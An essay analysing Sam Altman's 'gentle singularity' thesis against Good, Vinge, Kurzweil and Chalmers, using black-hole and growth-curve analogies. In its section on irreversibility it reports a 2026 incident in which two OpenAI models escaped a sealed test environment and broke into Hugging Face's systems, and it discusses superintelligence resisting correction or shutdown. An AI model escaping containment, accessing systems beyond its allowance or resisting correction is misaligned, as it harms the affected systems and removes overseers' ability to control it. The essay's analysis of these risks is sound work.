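# The Gentle Singularity: Sam Altman's Claim That AI Takeoff Has Begun, and Its Critics

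## What Altman's essay claims and where its terms come from

The gentle singularity is the idea that artificial intelligence will overtake human intelligence gradually enough for people to adapt along the way, without a sudden break in ordinary life. The phrase comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He ended with the wish that humanity might "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Fortune (2025) reported the following week that his line about the takeoff had set off a heated argument on social media.

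Most of this vocabulary is older than the essay, and Altman defines little of it. In writing about AI, a singularity is the point or period at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and drives change too fast for people to predict, though authors differ on the details. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and Altman uses it as a metaphor for a point of no return. Together, his statements make up the gentle singularity thesis, which holds that AI takeoff has begun, is irreversible, proceeds smoothly and will feel manageable to those living through it.

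### Five claims

The thesis is easier to test in pieces. Altman's essay contains five claims:

1. Humanity has passed a point of no return. Altman does not name the event that took us past it, or what exactly nobody can now undo. The nearest he comes to a reason is that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", by which he means the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's models.
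2. Takeoff has started. Altman thinks humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence" and that existing tools already help researchers to build better ones.
3. Progress follows "one smooth curve". The curve is exponential, meaning that its doubling time stays constant, and Altman writes that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".
4. Living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". Altman puts a "probably" in front of this. He expects "whole classes of jobs" to go, and expects the world to grow rich fast enough to consider policies it never could before.
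5. The outcome will be good if developers solve alignment and access to superintelligence spreads widely. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Altman puts it first, and cheap, unconcentrated access second.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. AI could improve along a regular exponential and still put people out of work faster than governments can respond, in which case Altman would be right about the pace of progress but wrong about what it is like to live through. Takeoff could also have started without being irreversible. Altman doesn't separate the claims in his short, informal essay, so a reader who accepts one can easily feel committed to the rest.

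Altman dates some of his predictions. He says that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had already arrived in 2025 and could do "real cognitive work". Systems that can figure out novel insights "will likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He predicts that by 2030 one person will get much more done than in 2020. His forecasts beyond 2030 are looser and much more ambitious. By 2035, he says, humanity might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonisation the next.

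Altman writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He adds that the decade will probably be unlike any earlier time in other ways that are still very important.

### Three feedback loops

Altman's reason for expecting acceleration is that several processes now feed on their own results. He describes three.

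The first loop runs through research. Scientists use AI to work faster (Altman reports hearing from some who are two or three times more productive), and AI research can be sped up in the same way. Better tools help researchers find better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware, which yield better tools. If the loop could pack a decade of research into a year or a month, Altman writes, the rate of progress would be "quite different". He grants that this is not an AI system rewriting its own code without help, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each generation of AI builds a more capable next generation with little human help. By calling the current version "larval", Altman concedes that people still do much of the work, but he also implies that it will mature, and he offers no argument that it will.

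In the second loop, AI products create economic value, the value attracts investment in data centres, and the data centres run more powerful AI. Four months earlier, in his post *Three Observations* (2025), Altman stated that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it (I ≈ log R). Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Such diminishing returns would normally put investors off, but Altman argues that the social and economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, AI becomes about 32 times cheaper in eighteen months, compared with a factor of two under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips.

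The February formula is hard to reconcile with the June essay. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, it could grow exponentially only if resources grew far faster than exponentially. The "exponential" in Altman's smooth curve must therefore describe something else, such as spending, falling prices or economic effects, and he never says which. The formula also makes smooth progress depend on investors as much as on science, because progress would slow if they stopped multiplying their spending.

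The third loop depends on robots. Manufacturers would build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and these would then run the whole supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories. They would also make more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres. In June 2025 Altman wrote only that robots building robots "aren't that far off". As the automation spreads, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about three thousandths of a cent at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour.

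*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models. Chip production will probably come last and has the longest delays because it requires building factories. Altman's research loop covers both software and chip technology, and his robots belong to chip production. His investment loop has no equivalent in Forethought's scheme, which covers only what AI itself improves. These distinctions matter to Altman's claim that the singularity will be gentle, because acceleration through software alone could arrive within a few rounds of model training, while acceleration that depends on new mines and factories would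 give people years to adjust. Altman does not say which loop he expects to contribute most.

### Good's explosion

The idea that AI could improve itself goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

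Altman keeps Good's loop and his proviso, which becomes a condition about alignment, but changes the starting point. Good's explosion begins with a machine that already beats every human at everything, including machine design, whereas Altman's begins with tools that make human researchers faster. That condition is much easier to meet, which is the main reason he could announce in 2025 that takeoff was under way.

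Good's 1965 argument does not specify whether the intelligence explosion would take days or decades, so a slow one is consistent with it, though it may strain the metaphor. Later readers added the idea that the explosion would be sudden. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the idea as AI becoming godlike almost instantly once it crosses a threshold of capability, and reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety heard in San Francisco centres on an event of that sort.

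### Vinge's break

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) cites an earlier use of the word, in the mathematician Stan Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. They had discussed technological progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, so it reaches infinity at a finite date, which exponential growth never does.

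Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it we would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought it might arise in four ways: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. Once superhuman intelligence drove progress, it would create still greater intelligence in even less time. Vinge called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps surprising even the researchers who caused it, and the human era would end shortly afterwards.

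Altman keeps Vinge's superhuman intelligence and his sense that nobody can stop it from coming. Vinge had argued that if the singularity can happen it will, because each advance brings such great economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. But Altman leaves out the break Vinge predicted, in which we discard our existing models and a post-human era begins. He describes people swimming in lakes and doing jobs that will look "very fake" to us yet satisfy those who do them.

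Altman and Vinge agree more closely on how people get used to progress. Altman writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". In his example, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. Vinge similarly predicted that radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly and that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs. But he saw these as symptoms of the singularity's approach. He thought its arrival would be different, and might still come as a great surprise after everyone had grown used to the idea. Altman applies the description of the approach to the whole event. If Vinge's account is right, a calm 2025 is to be expected shortly before a singularity and is little evidence of how the singularity will feel.

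Vinge's essay also describes a gentler path, intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks extend what people can do. This was "proceeding very naturally", often without its developers recognising it for what it was, and Vinge guessed that it might be a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI. A process that people advance without noticing is close to what Altman would later describe.

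### Kurzweil's period

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the singularity from a point into a stretch of time. His 2005 book *The Singularity is Near* defines it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil was already comparing the approaching singularity to a black hole, which alters matter and energy as they accelerate towards its event horizon, and he expected every institution to change as the singularity approached. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reviewer on the internet forum LessWrong found this definition vaguer than the older one, which had tied the word to the arrival of machine superintelligence. The complaint is fair, and the vagueness also leaves room for a singularity that unfolds over decades.

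Altman's smooth curve also comes from Kurzweil. In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil points out that a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He warns that people therefore judge the future by the pace of the recent past and underestimate what is coming. Altman makes the same point about the curve, but offers it as a reason to expect that people will cope.

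Altman's essay omits the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve, the point where it seems to turn from nearly horizontal to nearly vertical, which Kurzweil believed we were close to. It also gives the merger between people and machines a smaller role. Kurzweil expects most "human" intelligence to become non-biological and treats this as a core feature of the singularity, whereas in Altman's essay "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'" while many others live much as before. Kurzweil is also not a pure gradualist, since a magazine article that followed the book couples the merger with a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence".

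Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted talk of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A reference page on LessWrong assigns them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. In its strong form, the first school holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which make prediction possible. Altman takes the curve from the first school, the horizon from the second and self-improvement from the third.

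### From "The Merge" to the gentle singularity

Altman's tone was less soothing in *Machine Intelligence* (2015), a two-part post he published before the founding of OpenAI. The first part set out why people should fear machine intelligence. His gradualism appeared two years later in *The Merge* (2017), a blog post in which he suggested that people had stopped using the word "singularity" partly because "it implies a single moment in time", while the joining of humans and machines looked like a gradual process. "And gradual processes are hard to notice", he added. He believed the merge had begun a few years earlier. Phones, he wrote, told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. People were improving the algorithms while being changed by them, in what Altman called a phase of co-evolution that "probably cannot be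 stopped".

The 2017 essay already outlines three of the five claims Altman made in 2025: that the process has begun, is irreversible and is gradual. But in 2017 he thought "singularity" was a poor word for such a process. By 2025 he was using it with the meaning he had earlier reserved for "the merge", and the later essay uses both terms in one sentence: "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly."

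Altman's tone changed more between the two posts than the mechanism he described. In 2017 he warned that things were "going to get a lot weirder", and in 2025 he found them "much less weird" than they should be. The 2025 essay leaves out the earlier argument that merging is probably humanity's best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. It also leaves out the alternative he imagined, in which humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

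Altman's description of the growth curve also became milder. In 2017 he wrote that computer hardware and the number of capable people working on AI were each growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast." Multiplying two exponentials gives only a faster exponential, so he misused the term, but it is clear enough that he then expected the process to outpace people.

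The Nation (2026) criticized Altman by contrasting the old post with a May 2026 message in which he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people". It concluded that until very recently he had not expected humanity to last long in its current form.

### Is it still the singularity?

The objection that Altman has changed the subject dates back to "The Merge". Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that the traditional singularity was a theory about machines improving so fast that predicting the future becomes pointless. Altman's merge, by Hudson's account, was about when human intelligence might start to accelerate, which assumes that the machines "will want to bring us with them". Hudson was also fairly sure that no merge had begun. A slightly adjusted version of the criticism applies to the 2025 essay. Altman's account no longer requires machines to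 bring people along by merging with them, but it does require them to leave people in a world they recognise, which he makes conditional on solving alignment.

The dispute intensified after Altman declared in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel used the word differently in *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems*, an article in The Atlantic. They see signs that a singularity may already be here, but one that people created through the incentives, capital and competitive pressure behind the AI race. This is closer to von Neumann's sense than to Vinge's, because human affairs stop running as before while people still drive the change.

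The word "singularity" has also been loosening in general use. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". This definition doesn't require a superhuman machine or a point past which prediction fails, and Altman's larval loop would already meet it. The loop would not meet Vinge's standard, which requires a greater-than-human intelligence to be driving progress. Whether it meets Kurzweil's depends on whether the pace of change has become fast enough to transform human life for good, which people in the middle of it may be badly placed to judge.

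The disagreement over the word is therefore partly about what counts as evidence. People who follow Good or Vinge will look for a machine that is better at design than its own designers, while those who accept the looser meaning need only a measurable speed-up of AI research by AI, which they can look for in the laboratories' own records.

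## Can a point of no return lie on a smooth curve?

Altman writes that we are "past the event horizon", which implies that we have crossed a point of no return. He also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that, by his account, looks the same from any point on it, which implies that no date differs in kind from the next. The two claims are compatible on some readings, though not all of those readings are comforting. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives a definite account of what it is like to cross an event horizon, so the metaphor is a good place to begin.

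### What a falling person feels

The speed needed to escape a black hole rises smoothly as a traveller approaches the event horizon, which has no solid surface. It is a tenth of the speed of light at a hundred times the horizon's radius and half the speed of light at four times the radius. At the horizon it equals the speed of light, which nothing can exceed, so anything that crosses cannot return.

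The traveller feels a different quantity, the tide. Gravity pulls harder on the feet than on the head, because the feet are closer to the hole, and the difference stretches the body. At the horizon the stretching is c²/r² for each metre of height, where c is the speed of light and r is the horizon's radius. Heavier holes have larger horizons, so they are gentler to enter. A hole of ten solar masses has a radius of about 30 kilometres, and at its horizon the pull on two points a metre apart differs by about 10⁸ m/s², ten million times Earth's gravity. The tide would kill a person more than a thousand kilometres outside the horizon.

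The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has the mass of about four million suns and a radius of more than 12 million kilometres. At its horizon, gravity changes by less than 0.001 m/s² per metre, so the difference between a tall person's head and feet is roughly a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, far too little to notice. *The event horizon is near*, a short web post that proposes "event horizon" as a better name for Kurzweil's singularity, says the gravitational gradient rips apart anyone who gets near one, which is true only of small black holes.

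The fall stays comfortable until its last second. Someone who has fallen freely from far away reaches the centre in a time of 2r/3c after crossing a horizon of radius r, which for the Milky Way's black hole is about half a minute. The stretching depends only on the time left, not on the hole's mass. With τ seconds to go, the difference in acceleration is 4/(9τ²) m/s² per metre. One second from the end, a two-metre body feels a difference of less than a tenth of Earth's gravity between its ends. A tenth of a second from the end, the difference is nine times Earth's gravity, and it quadruples every time the remaining time halves.

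So people can cross a threshold without feeling it, as Altman's claim requires, but an uneventful crossing is no evidence about what follows. Right after his sentence about the event horizon, Altman says that things are "at least so far" less weird than they should be. A traveller ten seconds past the horizon of a large black hole could truthfully say the same. Near a small black hole, the pain comes before the horizon, while a powerful enough rocket could still escape. Neither a calm year nor a turbulent one therefore shows whether we can still turn back.

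The philosopher Nick Bostrom, founder of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, used the same image after Altman's July 2026 announcement that we are "in the singularity". He told Business Insider, as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that people who fall into a black hole at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon", after which they are "henceforth forever separated from the rest of the universe", yet to them "everything still seems the same as before". The comparison explains how we might have crossed without noticing, but it doesn't show that we have. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems cannot keep learning, and compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job.

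Altman also borrows from physics when he writes that the singularity happens bit by bit "from a relativistic perspective". He presumably means only that change seems less abrupt from the inside than it did in advance, but in relativity a fall into a black hole looks gradual to the people who stay outside. Light from the traveller takes longer and longer to escape, so distant observers see the traveller slow down, redden and fade without ever crossing the horizon. By the traveller's own watch, the fall is over in half a minute.

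Any announcement that the horizon has been crossed is also hard to support. *The event horizon is near* notes that the horizon always appears to be further down to someone falling in. Physicists define an event horizon as the edge of the region from which no signal will ever escape. Its position depends partly on what falls in later, so no measurement at one place and time can locate it. Likewise, a claim that AI has passed a point of no return is about everything people could still decide to do. Observations made in 2025 support it only when combined with a reason to think that no later decision could reverse the course.

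### An exponential has no landmarks

Suppose a quantity doubles every year. Ten years ago it was about a thousandth of its present level, and in ten years it will be about a thousand times its present level. On a chart scaled to today's value, the past looks flat and the future looks vertical. A chart scaled to the value at any other date would have the same shape, because shifting an exponential in time only multiplies it by a constant: 2^(t+s) = 2^s × 2^t. Altman is therefore right that the curve "always" looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but because it looks that way from every date, its shape is not evidence that 2025 was special.

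Kurzweil's "knee" has the same problem. If a chart of yearly doubling ends in year 10, the line seems to turn upward around year 7, and if it ends in year 20, around year 17. The bend always appears about three doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the line is straight and has no bend. Altman was right to leave the knee out, but without it his curve has no feature that "past the event horizon" could refer to.

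Those who think the singularity has begun, or is about to, disagree about the date. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several answers. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" 2026. Elon Musk announced it in January and Altman in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its "foothills".

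Altman's dates are not consistent either. He said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, and in July 2026 that it was in the singularity. Then in December 2026, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". The first and last statements can both be true, since a black hole's singularity lies some way beyond its event horizon. The July and December statements are inconsistent unless the meaning of "singularity" changed between them.

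A smooth exponential would produce this kind of disagreement, because nothing on it distinguishes one date from another. Stripe's date does have data behind it. The company told Kahn that from January it saw unusual and sustained spikes in many of its measures. New sign-ups rose 50% on the year before, the biggest jump it had recorded, and the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. But a jump of that sort is a break in the trend. If Stripe's figures do date the singularity, they do so by departing from Altman's smooth curve. (Adoption may of course jump while the ability of the underlying models grows steadily, so the figures don't refute him.)

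### A threshold needs a second quantity

A black hole shows how a smooth curve can contain a point of no return. The escape speed rises smoothly toward the center, and the horizon lies where it reaches a fixed limit, the speed of light. Similarly, the current above a waterfall quickens gradually, and the point of no return for a canoe is where the water moves faster than the paddler can paddle. Nothing in the water marks this point, and it is farther downstream for a stronger paddler.

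A point of no return can therefore lie on a smooth curve, provided that somebody names the second quantity that the curve crosses. For AI, it might be people's ability to supervise the systems, what they would lose by giving them up, or the speed at which governments can act. Altman describes only the rising curve, so a reader cannot tell whether the two crossed in 2025, will cross later, or will never cross because the ability to respond is also growing.

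The same gap weakens his evidence that the curve is comfortable to live on. He asks readers to recall how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were like. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) On an exponential curve, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in the next five years as in the last five, but it grows by a much larger amount. If it starts at 1 and doubles yearly, it gains 31 units in the first five years and 992 in the next five. The two periods may feel alike if people adapt in proportion to what they already have. But if they can retrain or pass laws only at a fixed rate, change will outpace them at some date, and the curve's shape won't show beforehand when that will be.

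### Smooth growth that runs out of time

Smooth curves other than exponentials can also start gently. One example is the hyperbolic formula x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the time in years. It starts at 1, grows at first by about 10% a year, and reaches 2 at year 5. An exponential that doubles every five years also starts at 1 and reaches 2 at year 5.

| Year | Exponential, doubling every five years | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − 0.1t) |
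|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 |

For the first five years the exponential and the hyperbola never differ by more than about 6%, so they would be hard to tell apart in slightly noisy data. At year 10 the exponential has reached 4 and the hyperbola has no value. The hyperbola's first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that fifteen months. In mathematics "smooth" means roughly that a curve has no jumps or corners, and the hyperbola is smooth at every moment before year 10, though it is gentle only at first. The stretching of a body inside a black hole, which grows as one over the square of the time left, belongs to the same family.

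The mathematical sense of "singularity" fits this kind of growth, and the function that breaks down is the rate of progress, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. The same work quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. That is thirty doublings, which an ordinary exponential reaches without anything breaking down.

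Nothing real becomes infinite, so hyperbolic growth must slow before its final date, but it can become very fast first. If a physical limit stopped the growth in the table at 100, people in year 9 would still see a tenfold rise in under eleven months.

Hyperbolic growth also doesn't have to be fast. Exponential growth adds an amount proportional to x in each period, and the hyperbola above adds an amount proportional to x². If the amount added is instead proportional to x^1.1, only slightly more than in the exponential case, the formula still reaches infinity at a finite date, but starting from the same 10% a year it takes a century. Growth models of AI research are attempts to estimate how far the true exponent lies above or below 1. Altman's "smooth" is compatible with all of these cases, and only his "exponential" rules out the explosive ones. He gives no argument for "exponential" beyond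 the look of the curve.

### What Chalmers's argument leaves open

The formulas describe growth without explaining why machine intelligence would grow at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the reasoning in premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs:

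1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems.

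Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ by pointing out that most methods of building software can be improved, so whichever method produces a human-level machine will probably soon produce a better one. The step to AI++ rests on Good's loop and on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious threat to this thesis. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If a gain of 10% leads only to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

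None of this determines how long a generation takes. At two years each, those forty-nine generations would take nearly a century. Chalmers also describes a faster case, in which each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. In calendar time, the generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit within four years. The gain in intelligence per generation is the same in both cases, but the second produces an explosion rather than a slow climb because the designers keep getting faster.

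Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In a loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity. He prefers a middle sense, growth through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not that growth speeds up. He also stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Under his preferred sense, "gentle singularity" is not a contradiction. Altman's larval starting point also fits, because Chalmers allows that the recursion could in principle begin with a machine far below human level, as long as it could improve itself. But he says it is not obvious that such machines will exist.

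Chalmers also points out that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling can also straighten the curves above. If we plot 1 − 1/x instead of x, the hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches the top of the scale after ten years. The claim that intelligence follows a smooth exponential therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure. Altman, whose own formula makes intelligence the logarithm of resources, doesn't specify one.

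Some critics would reject the measure altogether. Riemer and Peter argue, in a passage that The Week quotes, that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers anticipated this objection and rebuilt the argument so that it doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs only some capacity, such as programming skill, that improves the ability to create systems with more of that capacity, plus a link between it and other things that people care about. Whether the link holds is an open question for each of those things, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. An explosion in programming could therefore coexist with slow change elsewhere. That would be gentle in a sense, though not because all progress lies on one curve.

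The words "absent defeaters" matter most for Altman's claim of irreversibility. Even if every premise is true, the argument concludes only that machines far beyond us will come unless something stops them. Irreversibility requires that nothing can stop them any more, and that does not follow from any fact about growth. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people or their machines might choose not to go on. A defender of irreversibility has to show that they can no longer make that choice.

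### What exactly can nobody undo?

Nobody can unlearn the scientific insights that Altman says are behind us, so AI has passed a point of no return in the sense that every science does. But people do not have to use what they know. Governments have known how to build nuclear weapons since the 1940s, yet they have dismantled most of the warheads they once held. A stronger claim has to be about what people do with the knowledge, and it could rest on physical, economic or political grounds.

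On the physical reading, machines have escaped human control, or soon will, and nobody could stop them by any means. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard reason to fear this. A superintelligence could outthink people and invent tools they lack, so it might become "unstoppably powerful". Since its designers would choose its original motivations, he considers it crucial that they choose human-friendly ones. If such a machine existed and resisted correction, the comparison with a black hole would be nearly exact.

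The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that no such machine exists. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he writes, "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". His test case is an incident from July 2026. Riemer and Peter recount that two OpenAI models escaped their sealed test environment during an internal security evaluation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. In his view, a system is not uncontrollable if people had to give it such a large head start.

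The incident shows that people can unintentionally lose control of a system for a while, but not that they could not regain it. Marcus partly concedes the first point when he says that we already have poorly controlled AI. Altman's own essay also counts against the physical reading, since it says humanity was "close to building" superintelligence, which means that the machine that might be impossible to stop did not yet exist in June 2025. Marcus's objection therefore succeeds, but only for the present. He accepts that a later superintelligence "could be out of our control" unless work on safety improves radically, though he does not expect superintelligence this decade.

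The economic reading is more promising for Altman. He writes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day, for increasingly important tasks, and that the value it creates has started a compounding build-out of infrastructure. On this reading the off switch works, but using it would cause a greater economic loss each year, until nobody able to use it would be willing to. Marcus's objection does not apply to this version, and he partly supports it when he says that we leave the systems running "mainly because of greed". In Chalmers's terms, we have the capacity to stop but lack the motivation.

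The evidence on dependence is mixed. The number of one-person firms has risen by 20% since 2025, according to a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that Kahn cites, while the number of new firms with several people has stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents doing work that a founder would otherwise have hired someone to do. Such a firm has no staff to fall back on if it loses the agents. But some companies have been able to reverse course. Marcus points to employers who boasted of replacing workers with AI and then quietly hired people again, and to a Wall Street Journal report in which executives blamed the cost and limitations of the technology.

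Unlike an event horizon, which a traveller can only cross inwards, people can cross an economic threshold in either direction. Stopping becomes more expensive as people come to depend on AI, but the perceived danger of carrying on can rise too. If the perceived danger grows faster, a society that would not have stopped one year might stop the next.

The political reading depends on who "we" are when Marcus says that we can shut AI off. Each company can switch off its own machines, and each government can act within its own borders, but none of them controls the rest. Vinge had already argued that a ban would only let someone else get there first. Chalmers heard the same view from cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built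 it first. If everyone reasons this way, development continues even though every participant can switch off its own machines and some would prefer to stop.

Of the three readings, this one best fits the claim that the process was already irreversible in 2025, when the technology was still easy to turn off. But it depends on what people believe about one another, which an enforceable agreement would change. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes the inevitability of superintelligence as a narrative that technology leaders promote, along with the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from it. O'Sullivan has a point about the effect of such talk, whatever the motive. Unlike a claim about where a black hole's horizon lies, the claim that AI can no longer be stopped may help make itself true by discouraging the people who would have tried to stop it.

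Late in 2026, the companies began to act as if they could still choose at least the pace. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and that OpenAI had proposed limits on superintelligence.

### Readings that hold together

Altman's claims about the horizon and the curve conflict only if the curve's shape is supposed to reveal the horizon, and no exponential's shape can do that. Both claims can be true if we also consider a second quantity, but each version of this argument has a drawback.

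If the second quantity is the physical ability to contain a machine, a smooth rise in AI capability could carry us past it without any sudden change. The thesis is then coherent and dangerous, but "we are past" was false when Altman wrote it. If it is instead the willingness of companies and governments to stop, "we are past" may have been true, but it is a prediction about decisions they have not yet made, including Altman's own as head of OpenAI.

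A critic can also consistently accept the claim of gradual change and reject the rest. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whose Forbes article The Week quotes, accepts that a "gentler singularity" may be under way as AI steadily reshapes work and research, but denies that anyone has shown "a point of no return". Marcus is closer to this position than his tone suggests. He doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations remember as the singularity, and he and Altman agree on that.

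The version that best fits Altman's later statements treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled and its timing as open. According to Stanciuc, Altman said in December 2026 that AI laboratories would need common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Such limits might delay superintelligence, much as a traveller past the horizon of the black hole at the Milky Way's centre can fire a rocket to delay the end. No manoeuvre can make that fall last much longer than a minute, but nobody knows of a comparable maximum for AI, so the delay might be decades or only months. A curve kept smooth by such limits would still differ from the one in the 2025 essay, where smoothness was a property of exponential growth and required no intervention.

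## Where a gentle singularity fits among models of AI takeoff

Altman's 2025 essay assumes that progress will stay smooth without anyone having to restrain it. Researchers had by then argued over that assumption for nearly two decades, at first in prose and later with growth models borrowed from economics. Even gradualists mostly expected a faster takeoff than Altman describes.

### One laboratory or many

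In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". They later collected the posts in a book. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be both fast and local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of such a takeoff. In this scenario, a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny by world standards finds a big innovation in the system's software architecture. After applying it, the team and its AI improve so quickly that nobody else can catch up.

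Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the disagreement as a question about returns, meaning how much new ability a machine gains from effort spent improving its own design as it becomes more capable. He proposed that each side formally write down its curve for these returns and say which possibilities it thinks the historical record has already ruled out. Later growth models do roughly that.

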